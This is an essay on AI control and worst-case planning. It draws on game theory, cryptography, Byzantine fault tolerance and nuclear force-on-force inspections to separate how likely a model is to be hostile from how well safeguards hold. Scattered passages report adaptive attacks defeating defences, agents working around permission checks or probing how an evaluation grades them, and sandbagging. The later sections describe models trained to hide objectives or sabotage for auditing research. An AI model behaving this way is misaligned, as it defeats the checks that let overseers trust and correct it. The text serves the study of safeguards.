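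The same problem arises when developers rely on several alignment techniques at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They checked seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capability, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses.

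The formula averages over all the inputs that arrive, but Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix. An opponent who finds one input that both filters miss can send it every time. If the filters always treat the same input the same way, together they will then stop nothing, although each would still stop 99% of the faults the developer tested it on. The opponent may also find that input quickly. If one input in 10,000 gets through, an opponent who tries inputs at random will need about 10,000 attempts on average, or just under three hours at one a second.

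When faults are random, a small overlap in what the two filters miss is nearly as good as none. But an opponent who can search and repeat will get past both filters as soon as they find an overlap, however small, while filters with no overlap will hold.

Probability is still useful against such an opponent. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even deliberate attacks look random to the defender, who doesn't know when a new one will succeed. They suggest measuring security by the average time until the first successful intrusion. The damage after that depends on how quickly the defender notices and fixes the vulnerability.

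### Four conditions

In these examples, an opponent does better than a random fault because some or all of four conditions hold:

1. It knows the defence, including what the defender checks and how.
2. It has an aim that the defence obstructs.
3. It can choose when to act.
4. It gets feedback between attempts and can change what it does next.

Knowing the defence was enough to reduce the inspector's catch rate from 10% to zero. For the same reason, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises the many academic tests that use attacks designed without the defence in mind. Such tests give a useful baseline, but a resourceful attacker who knows the defence will look for its particular weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats a published test as suspect if its adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence,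 because the testers most likely designed the adaptive attack badly.

An opponent who starts out knowing little can learn from feedback what works. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a test in which an AI attacker sees how an AI agent responded to its earlier attempts and adjusts, while the agent treats each attempt as new. The attacker's first attempt succeeded only 0–1% of the time. Because the attacker has had no feedback at that point, a developer can learn very little from this figure about a persistent attacker.

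Knowledge, timing and feedback are matters of degree, and they are dangerous only in combination with an aim. The aim need not be malicious. Von Stengel lists tax audits and fare evasion among the uses of inspection games, alongside arms control. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket usually has nothing against the inspector and just wants to travel for free. Jain, Pita and colleagues describe the player who moves second as one who "selfishly optimizes its own reward". The mathematics requires only that the opponent prefer some outcomes to others and choose its moves accordingly.

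An AI agent could meet this condition while trying to do its job. If a permission check blocks a task and the agent looks for a way around the check, the developer faces the same problem whether or not the agent is hostile. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how an evaluation graded them, which is not a malicious goal.

But something can do harm without having an aim in this sense. If an auditor blocks one route by which bias affects a lending model's decisions, the model won't search for another.

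### Misusers, training and deployed models

The table applies the four conditions to a human misuser, the training process and a model in use. "Open" marks entries that only evidence about particular models can settle.

| Condition | Human misuser | Training process | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | Often, from published research or from trying things out | None, though a check that affects the score influences what training produces | Open: depends on what the model has read or can work out |
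| An aim that the defence obstructs | Yes, by definition | No, though the score may reward something the check is meant to stop | Open: depends on what training has produced |
| A choice of when to act | Yes | No, the developer sets the schedule | Open: depends on whether the model can recognise a good opportunity |
| Feedback between attempts | Usually, until the developer cuts off access | Yes, if the results of the check affect the score or the developer's next changes | Partly up to the developer; whether the model makes use of it is open |

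The human misuser meets all four conditions, and adapting to a defence can make attacks far more successful. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero.

Training has no aim, as Pope says, but it can have feedback, and feedback can make a check less reliable even when nobody intends it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes how this happens to honest statisticians. An analyst sets some data aside, called the holdout, to test conclusions drawn from the rest. If the analyst adjusts the analysis after each test and reuses the same holdout, the conclusions can come to fit chance features of that data, and the test then makes them look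 better than they are. The paper offers a remedy based on differential privacy, which limits how much an answer reveals about the data behind it. The remedy restricts what the analyst learns from each test, so it doesn't depend on the analyst's motives.

Gradient descent can also serve as an attacker's tool. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes an image classifier that was 88% confident that a picture showed a tabby cat. After barely visible changes to the picture, the classifier was 99% confident that it showed guacamole. Researchers find such changes by gradient descent, much as in training, but they adjust the picture instead of the model's weights and try to increase the error instead of reducing it. The researchers choose the aim here, but gradient descent is very good at finding whatever it is used to search for, including holes in a defence.

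The deployed model is the hardest of the three to classify. It may have read published research on the kinds of safeguards its developer uses, but it may not be able to tell which ones apply to it. A long task gives the model many chances to act, but it gains from choosing among them only if it can tell that the developer checks some more closely than others.

Feedback is the factor developers can control most. Within a task, an agent usually sees at once whether a command worked or a safeguard blocked it. It carries what it learned into the next task only if it has some kind of memory, another copy can leave it a message, or the developer trains it on records of what happened. A developer can restrict all three without knowing what the model wants, but this also makes it harder for the agent to learn from its honest mistakes.

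## What a worst-case assumption does and does not assert

A developer who adopts AI control's worst-case assumption settles every open question about the deployed model at once, by supposing that it knows the safeguards, wants something they obstruct, can choose when to act and learns from each attempt. This gives engineers something definite to design against, but they learn nothing about the model by supposing it. Political theorists, statisticians, cryptographers and computer engineers have long planned this way, often while saying that they didn't believe the worst was true.

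### Hume's knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume endorsed a maxim already common among political writers. It held that anyone designing a constitution should assume that every man is a knave who acts only from private interest. Otherwise, these writers said, people's liberties depend on their rulers' goodwill, which gives them no security. Hume admitted that it seems strange "that a maxim should be true in politics, which is false in fact".

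Part of Hume's explanation was that people behave worse in politics than in private, because their own party will approve of whatever they do for it. The other part was that an assembly follows its majority, so if self-interest moves 51 of 100 members, the assembly acts as if it moved all of them. A designer who assumes that everyone is a knave will therefore be right about what the constitution has to withstand, even though the assumption is false of many individuals.

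The maxim is much worse as a prediction. The House of Commons controlled the money the Crown needed to govern, and Hume thought it could have used this to take all the Crown's powers, one after another. Cicero or Tacitus, he wrote, would have expected any body with such an opportunity to take it, and "experience shews they would have been mistaken". In his account, the Commons held back and the constitution survived because the Crown could give offices to individual members, and because some members were honest and disinterested.

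According to The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended the maxim by arguing that even a few acts of knavery by politicians can do great harm, so the rules should guard against them. This is closer to the reasoning behind AI control, where a single hostile model might be enough to do great harm.

### Nature as an opponent

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for people who have to make a decision without knowing how likely the various possibilities are. They should find the worst result that each option could have, and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. If L(x, s) is the loss from option x when the world turns out to be in state s, the rule chooses the x that achieves

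min over x of (max over s of L(x, s))

This rule is called minimax because it minimises the maximum loss. When the figures are gains, it is called maximin. Sniedovich, in *Wald's mighty maximin*, describes it as a game in which the decision maker moves first and nature responds with the state that is worst for that choice. Nature has the same role as the opponent who knows which ten places the inspector will check.

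Wald wrote in 1950 that one could hardly say that nature wanted to maximise the statistician's risk, but that since nature's choice was unknown, it might be reasonable to behave as if it did. Sniedovich similarly says that nature in this game personifies uncertainty, or more precisely the decision maker's perception of it.

In one of Sniedovich's examples, a public facility needs protection from natural disasters. The table gives the total cost of each level of protection, including any damage, in millions of dollars.

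| Protection | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The minimax rule chooses very high protection, because it never costs more than 12. In the first four scenarios, every other option is cheaper.

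This choice doesn't show that the planner expects scenario 5, because a planner who uses minimax hasn't estimated how likely that scenario is. The choice would be the same if scenario 5 came once in a thousand years. If the planner were trying to minimise the average cost, it would be fair to infer that they expect scenario 5. High protection costs 6 + 7p on average, where p is the probability of scenario 5, and this exceeds 12 only if p is above 6/7, or about 86%.

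Sniedovich compares the extra cost to an insurance premium, and the premium can be absurdly high. In another example, one option yields 3 in all ten scenarios, while another yields at least 2 and averages about 450. Someone following the worst-case rule would choose the first option because its worst result is better. Planning for the worst is a poor general policy, and makes sense mainly when the options' worst results differ enough to outweigh every other difference between them.

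### The constant eavesdropper

Buck Shlegeris, who later helped to found AI control research, took an example from cryptography in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). The inventors of public key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message they sent. A cryptographer can accept that usually nobody is listening and still prefer this assumption, because it is simple and because a method that defeats a constant eavesdropper will also defeat an occasional one. If no such method exists, the cryptographer learns that people will have to keep eavesdroppers away by some other means.

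Internet engineers later wrote a similar assumption into their guidance. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, a document from the IETF, which sets the internet's technical standards, quotes the 2003 version. Under that guidance, designers should assume that an attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers. But they should generally assume that nobody has broken into either computer, because it is extraordinarily difficult to protect against an attacker who has.

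Planners choose the limits of a worst case, as the engineers did in the second half of this guidance. They were deciding which problems a protocol should solve, and they left out one that a protocol could do little about. Their choice would make no sense as a description of the world, because an attack doesn't become rarer by being hard to defend against.

In 2013, leaks revealed that governments were intercepting internet traffic on a huge scale. Jennings, Hardie and colleagues (2015), in *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance*, then drew up a new threat model from "published, verified attacks". The engineers of 2003 had been wise to assume an eavesdropper, but people learned about the surveillance from the leaks, not from that assumption.

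### Traitors and a cracked diode

In computer engineering, a Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component can do anything, including sending different information to different parts of the system. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals surround a city and have to agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors. When the paper applies this story to real computers, "loyal" simply means "nonfaulty".

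Three generals can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending them different orders.

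A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision. In general, coping with m traitors takes 3m + 1 generals.

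Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains how many more machines a service that keeps copies of its data needs under a worst-case assumption about failures. Surviving f failures takes 2f + 1 machines if they fail only by stopping, but 3f + 1 if they can fail in any way. To survive a single failure, the service needs four machines instead of three.

With three machines, the service can act once two of them have recorded a request, because if one of those two then stops, the other still has the record. But if a failed machine can also give false answers, one of the two might be faulty, and the other might not be enough to outvote it. The service therefore waits for three machines to record the request, and needs a fourth in case one never replies. Any two groups of three out of the four machines share at least two members. At least one of these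 works correctly, so it carries a correct record from one request to the next.

A designer can pay for the fourth machine without expecting sabotage. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives both malicious attacks and software errors as reasons for this kind of protection, since either can make a machine behave arbitrarily.

NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes a failure that involved no malice. In May 2008, while a space shuttle was loading fuel, one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and the ground crew had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting the last two split as well, so that no two computers agreed. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to the computers, which were not faulty themselves. The crack made some of the electrical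 pulses too short. The less sensitive receivers missed these pulses first, and the others missed them as the crack widened. The shuttle had enough computers to tolerate the fault, but its designers had not written the fault-handling software correctly. If they had designed it to handle a component that deliberately misleads the others, it would also have handled the cracked diode.

Sometimes an engineer does have to ask which kind of fault to expect. Lamport and his co-authors consider how to stop a faulty processor from forging another's signature. If the processor malfunctions at random, simple arithmetic makes a successful forgery about as likely as a lucky guess. If "a malicious intelligence" is guiding it, the designer needs cryptography. The voting scheme works in either case, so using it is not evidence that anyone expects malice.

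### Shlegeris's reasons for planning for the worst

Shlegeris thought that people in AI alignment often confuse different reasons for worst-case thinking. He wrote the essay, which lists six such reasons, after noticing that he had confused them himself.

| Reason to plan for the worst | Example | Is there an adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | An unaligned AI finds a harmful plan that ten clever reviewers miss | Yes |
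| Most of the possibilities are bad | Training selects from possible models, most of which are misaligned | Not in the selection, though the resulting model may be one |
| You want a solution that works in general | The cryptographer assumes a constant eavesdropper | There need not be |
| Your work matters most in bad scenarios | Someone who thinks disaster unlikely studies the scenarios where it is a real danger | There need not be |
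| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | A terrorist joins the team that labels the training data | In some of the scenarios, each of them improbable |
| People tend to be too optimistic | Projects take longer than their planners expect | There need not be |

Planners who assume the worst case for different reasons should reply differently to someone who says that a scenario is far-fetched. A planner who faces an optimiser should keep the assumption. The harmful action may be one in a billion, but something is looking for it, so the critic has to show that nothing is looking or that there is nothing it could find. A planner who wants a general solution can concede that the scenario is surprisingly bad, because a solution to it would probably work in whatever situation turns out to be real. This planner should give up the assumption only if it makes the problem impossible.

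Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested dividing the list into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to concentrate on the cases where they do. The first two reasons are of the first kind. Wanting a general solution and wanting to work where it matters most are only reasons of the second kind.

Shlegeris's argument about where work matters most can lead people to plan for a scenario other than the one they think most likely. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances. A little more progress then reduces the chance of catastrophe in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of catastrophe. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same progress does about 25 times as much good in the middle of the curve. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should therefore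 prepare for a world that is worse than they expect, and a pessimist who thinks it nearly certain should prepare for a better one.

Only the first reason in the table, that the model is working against the researchers, would justify inferring from control's method that the model is an adversary. But researchers would have to know this before choosing the method, so their choice can't be the evidence for it. The second reason is also a claim about the world, but it concerns how common misaligned models are among those that training could produce.

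AI control combines the first reason with the third, which may be why it can sound like an accusation. A developer wants safeguards that work whatever the model is like, and so assumes that the model is hostile. A hostile model would optimise against the safeguards, so under that assumption even remote possibilities deserve attention. When a control researcher says that the model will find the gap, they mean that it will do so if it is hostile.

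Other arguments for worst-case analysis in AI are conditional in the same way. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) compares AI with quicksort, a sorting method that programmers like because it is usually fast, although it is slow on the worst inputs. The paper argues that tolerating poor worst-case performance is dangerous with highly capable AI, because a system with misaligned objectives will seek out edge cases and make every deployment a worst case. That is plausible for such a system, but it doesn't establish that a given system has misaligned objectives.

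*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which an imperfectly aligned system could cause a catastrophe. It notes that estimating the probability of this would require knowing how likely a system is to end up with one set of values instead of another. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in general, but accepts that worst-case results don't rule out success in restricted settings.

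### Splitting the risk in two

The chance of serious harm through a hostile model is the product of two others:

chance of harm = chance that the model is hostile × chance that a hostile model succeeds

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 2% chance of being hostile, and that a hostile model would succeed half the time without safeguards. The risk is then 2% × 50% = 1%. Safeguards that reduce the chance of success to 5% cut the risk tenfold, to 2% × 5% = 0.1%, without changing the chance that the model is hostile.

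The improvement would also be tenfold if the chance of hostility were 0.2% or 20%. Two engineers who disagree by a factor of a hundred about how likely the model is to be hostile can therefore agree completely about how well the safeguards work. A large part of control's appeal is that people can start work without first settling the harder question of whether the model is hostile.

Under the worst-case assumption, engineers set the first factor to 100% in a test so that they can study the second. The 5% is an estimate of how often a hostile model would succeed, and its accuracy depends on how well the red team plays that model. Someone who mistook the assumption for a finding would report a total risk of 5% instead of 0.1%, overstating it fiftyfold.

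A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, can make this division explicit. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out one for a company it calls RobotCorp. The probability of harm without human malice must be below 1 in 20,000, and the case allots half of this to scheming by an AI agent and half to mistakes, so each has a limit of 1 in 40,000. These limits are targets that the rest of the argument has to meet, so setting them equal doesn't imply that scheming and mistakes are equally likely.

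RobotCorp could meet the limit for scheming in different ways. If its agent had a 2% chance of being a schemer, the safeguards would have to stop all but one in 800 schemers. If the agent were certain to be a schemer, they would have to stop all but one in 40,000. If the chance were only one in 40,000, the company could meet the limit with no safeguards at all. An outsider who knew only that RobotCorp had met its limit couldn't tell which of these was true.

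For the same reason, a record without disasters doesn't settle whether a system is aligned. Großmann points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and that a misaligned one may cause none. Good safeguards make it more common for a misaligned system to cause no harm.

Safeguards can still help people learn about the first factor. A monitor may catch a model trying to disable its own oversight, which would be a reason to raise the 2%. DeepMind found mostly clumsy behaviour in its agents' coding tasks, which is some evidence for lowering it. But in both cases the evidence is the model's behaviour, and it would be just as strong if people had observed it without making the worst-case assumption.

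### What paying for safeguards reveals

The best reply to all this is that anyone can assume a model is hostile, but a company that pays people to watch its own model, and accepts slower work as a result, must think hostility is a real possibility.

The history of computing gives this reply some support. In the 1980s, Liskov's group deliberately ignored Byzantine faults because machines crashed often and crashes were simpler to handle. It took up the harder problem only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for proposals on survivability in 1997, by which time people thought they had to deal with malicious attacks. Even now, few systems use full protection against Byzantine faults. People mostly rely on preventing and detecting break-ins instead, according to lecture notes from MIT's *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2024). Eric Rescorla, in *The Internet Threat Model*, part of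 the textbook *SSL and TLS*, advises designers to work out which threats are realistic and which they can hope to counter, because otherwise they will try to counter everything and get nowhere.

So spending on control probably does imply a belief that the chance of the model being hostile is above some threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the safeguards cost $9 million and reduce a hostile model's chance of success from 50% to 5%, and that a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. On average, the safeguards save $4.5 billion (45% of $10 billion) multiplied by the chance that the model is hostile, so they are worth buying if that chance is above 0.2%. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.02%.

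A company that buys the safeguards may therefore be more than 99% sure that its model is harmless. An outsider can't infer the company's estimate of the risk from the purchase without knowing how much damage the company thinks an attack would do. Similarly, people with expensive houses may insure them against fire even if they think a fire is very unlikely.

The limits placed on an AI also depend on how cautious the person setting them is. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses a designer who lets an AI help decide which patients to treat, without knowing whether the AI is aligned. In one case, the designer can only limit how many patients the AI selects. If the limit is 100, an aligned AI can choose 100 patients who need the treatment, but a misaligned one can choose 100 who don't. The more weight the designer gives to the worst outcome, the lower the limit should be. Two designers who know the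 same things about an AI could therefore set different limits for it.

A company can adopt a worst-case assumption without believing that its AI is hostile. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) presents nuclear regulators as a model for AI safety. These regulators require several layers of defence and refuse to judge a plant by its expected outcome, even though a reactor has no hostile intent. A monitor that a company installs to catch a scheming agent will also catch an agent that has misread its instructions, and that benefit alone could justify installing it.

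The reply is still partly right. A developer's staff may know things about their models that outsiders don't, so their willingness to pay could be indirect evidence about the models, much as buying flood insurance is better evidence of flood risk when the buyers live by the river. But the purchase is then only a sign of what the staff know, so anyone who wants to find out whether the models are hostile would do better to ask for the observations that persuaded them.

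### The conditional that survives

How engineers plan therefore doesn't show what misaligned models are like, even given the best reply in favour of that inference. Security reasoning does still apply to a model if it is hostile, because a hostile model has a reason to look for the rare case in which the safeguards fail. Safeguards that work well on average then offer little reassurance.

Pope accepts this claim, which doesn't conflict with his view of training. But the claim doesn't cover everything called misalignment, such as the biased lending model, which isn't hostile.

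The original argument concludes that misuse is not the only problem that deserves security's pessimism, and whether that follows depends on what "deserves" means. If the question is how to plan, the conclusion is sound even without the step that failed, because a small chance of hostility is enough when the stakes are high, just as a small chance of a corrupt ruler was enough for Brennan and Buchanan. But if the question is whether misaligned models really do search for weaknesses and adapt as human attackers do, planning for that behavior doesn't show whether it occurs.

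## What a red team playing the model can show

A staged attack can show how well safeguards would hold if a model were hostile, but not whether it is hostile. Developers have a red team play the hostile model and count how often the team gets past the safeguards. How to interpret the count depends on which attacker the testers had in mind, what they told the team and what they counted as a success.

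### Attacking a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on nuclear plants since 1991. It calls them force-on-force inspections, and the law now requires one at every plant at least every three years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the imagined attacker in its "design basis threat", which lists the equipment, tactics and other characteristics that a plant must be able to defend against. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that this sets the maximum severity of attack that the guards must be able to repel. In 2007, after Congress told it what to consider, NRC revised the threat so that the attackers could form several teams and enter at several points. The threat is a standard for the guards to meet, and NRC can raise it even if no one has seen such an attack.

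The mock attackers know a good deal about the plant. According to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, inspectors first walk around the site, learn how many guards there are and where they stand, and try out attacks on a mock-up. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command. NRC also warns the plant's staff in advance, partly because the plant needs two sets of guards, one for the exercise and one to protect it from real attackers.

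The attackers try to reach, and pretend to destroy, enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic gear replaces weapons. The NRC calls an exercise effective if the guards properly carry out their protective strategy, and ineffective if they don't. An exercise is marginal if the attackers reach part of an essential set of equipment but the guards save the rest. It is indeterminate if something distorts the exercise so badly that nobody can determine the outcome.

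In 2025, the NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Bad weather and a lapse in government funding forced the NRC to cancel three more. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year.

The earlier record was much worse. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of NRC, gives the figures in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). By 1998, NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of them had failed to stop the attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman thinks security has improved significantly since then, and estimates that about 5–10% of plants now fail each year. (NRC's own count includes two years with no ineffective exercises.)

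These results measure how well plants are guarded. According to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the exercises are meant to find deficiencies in a plant's protective strategy, its security plan or the way it carries them out. The improvement since 1998 suggests that plants have become harder to attack, although the test changed as well. It doesn't suggest that there are fewer terrorists, because the guards would have got the same results in 2025 whether ten groups or none were planning an attack that year.

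Estimating the number of attackers requires investigating them. Lyman mentions that al-Qaeda considered striking a nuclear plant near New York on September 11. We know this from the 9/11 Commission's report, and no exercise at the plant could have revealed it.

### Adaptive by instruction

A good red team playing the part of an AI model studies the safeguards, looks for the best moment to act and changes its approach when an attempt fails. It therefore meets all four conditions for an adaptive opponent, but only because the developer asked it to. Using the team's behaviour as evidence that the model itself is adaptive would be circular.

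Suppose one developer has a harmless model and another has a schemer. They use identical safeguards and hire the same people to attack those safeguards. Both developers will get the same report, so neither can use it to tell which kind of model they have.

When the red team gets the model itself to carry out the attack, the developer learns what the model can do when told to attack. If the model gets past the safeguards, it has the skill to do so, but that doesn't show that it would use the skill unprompted.

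A failed attack by the model can be reassuring, because if the model can't defeat the safeguards even when it tries, its goals may not matter much for now. But a hostile model might deliberately do badly in the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer would then depend on the model's cooperation to find out whether it is dangerous.

A red team exercise assumes that the attacker exists. This assumption matters less for misuse, because developers already know from their users that attackers exist, so a red team playing a criminal only has to show what the criminal could achieve. A red team playing a misaligned model can show what such a model could achieve, but the developer needs other evidence that the model is misaligned.

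### How good the stand-in has to be

The red team's success rate applies to a hostile model only if the team is at least as capable as the model, knows at least as much about the safeguards, and searches at least as widely for weaknesses. The table shows whether the rate is too high or too low when the team and the model differ.

| Difference | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The team is less able | The model can analyse complicated code that the testers can't follow | The safeguards look stronger than they are |
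| The team knows less | The model has read about a weakness that the testers haven't heard of | The safeguards look stronger than they are |
| The team searches less widely | The testers have a week, while copies of the model carry out millions of tasks | The safeguards look stronger than they are |
| The team has advantages that the model lacks | The testers have a complete description of the safeguards | The safeguards look weaker than they are |

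The first three errors are the dangerous ones. If the 5% success rate in the earlier illustration came from a weak red team, and a hostile model would succeed 20% of the time, the total risk would be four times as high as the developer thought.

A successful attack is therefore easier to interpret than a failed one. It shows that the safeguards have a weakness, although a team with special advantages may have found one that the model would have missed. A failed attack shows only that this team didn't find a weakness with the time and knowledge it had.

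Shah and colleagues make a similar point about misuse. They call it naive to argue that outsiders won't be able to get a model to cause harm if the developer's own testers can't, because a bad actor "may put in much more effort than we do". To compensate, they suggest giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards to make the system easier to attack. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders may overlook the same things in testing that they overlooked in design.

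Giving the red team extra help also makes sense when it plays a misaligned model, but it is harder to know how much help is enough. Developers can study how criminals have attacked computer systems and how much effort they put in. Developers have much less evidence about hostile models that are more capable than the testers, and extra knowledge may not make up for a large difference in ability.

The people running a test may also have reasons to make the attackers weaker. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, before September 11 the mock force often included guards from the plant it was attacking, along with guards from other plants and state police. (Lyman instead says that NRC supplied the attackers.) NRC found that these mixed teams made the tests inconsistent. It now trains the attackers to its own standards and keeps their work separate from the plant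 guards' work.

NRC is now giving the plants a larger part in the tests again. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed letting plant owners write the detailed scenarios, subject to NRC's approval. The staff also planned to limit how many of the imagined attacker's capabilities one scenario could combine, and to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. They argued that pauses and simulations can distort the results, and that labels such as "effective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset.

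The commissioners went further in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), which approves the larger role for owners and says that outcomes should be about learning and correcting weaknesses. After the current three-year cycle, NRC is to switch to observing a single exercise run by the plant itself. The industry had proposed something similar before September 11. David Orrik, who then led the tests, called it a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford", according to Lyman.

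The staff's concern about distortion is reasonable, since a pause in an exercise can help either side. But limiting what the attackers may do can only help the guards. If plants do better under the new rules, it will be hard to tell whether their security has improved or the attackers have become easier to beat. An AI company that appoints the red team for its own safeguards has much the same conflict of interest.

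### Three hundred clean trials

Testing at random avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to imagine an attacker. Suppose a developer takes 300 tasks at random from an agent's ordinary work and finds that the safeguards failed in none of them. If each task has the same chance p of a failure, and the tasks are independent, then the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, one solves

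(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If the true failure rate were higher than about 1%, a run of 300 tasks without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains that medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the upper limit is 3/n for n patients. It also warns that seeing no side effects doesn't prove that a treatment has none, and that readers should ask how carefully the researchers looked. Likewise, 300 reviews that find no failure by the agent mean very little if the reviewer wouldn't recognise one.

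The 1% limit doesn't apply to an attack that someone chooses. Suppose the safeguards always fail on one kind of task that makes up one in 5,000 of the agent's tasks. A random sample of 300 tasks will contain none of that kind about 94% of the time. The developer will then correctly conclude that the safeguards fail in less than 1% of ordinary work. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can wait for such a task or create one, and will then succeed every time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such task, the developer would need a random sample of about 15,000 tasks.

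Replacing 300 random tasks with 300 red-team attacks doesn't fix the calculation, because the attacks aren't independent. The team learns from each attempt, and every attack draws on the same people's ideas. The attacks may be far more likely than random tasks to reveal a weakness, but if they reveal none, we can't use the formula to bound what another attacker could do.

The same caution applies to the nuclear exercises. If all 33 exercises in 2025 had been effective and independent, the formula would have put the failure rate below about 9%. But that figure would apply only to the kind of scenario that NRC inspectors write, and a real attacker might choose a different kind.

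### Planting a hidden aim

A red team that plays a hostile model knows its own aim, so nobody has to discover it. In an auditing game, researchers instead train a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and other people try to find it.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, ran such a game in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Four teams of people investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Each flaw was a tendency to give higher scores for something irrelevant, such as chocolate in recipes or film recommendations at the end of an answer. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever the reward models scored highly, even when this made its answers worse.

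The researchers gave it this objective in three stages. They trained it first on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, then to exploit most of them, and finally to conceal this when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the process on an openly available model but left five flaws out of the second stage. The model learned to exploit those as well, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim rather than just a list of habits. After the final stage, it almost never admitted to the objective under automated questioning.

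The game tests the auditors, because the researchers know what they planted and can tell whether the auditors found it. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or the auditors may have missed it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could play it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings found it 42% of the time. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

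The score also depends heavily on how the researchers plant the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all if those models had also had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

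In two other games, the result depended heavily on whether the planted model was trying to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but didn't train them to evade audits. A human auditor, working with an AI agent, had two hours to tell them apart from two harmless models, and classified all five correctly. The agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its report and scores. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it when summarising thousands of them.

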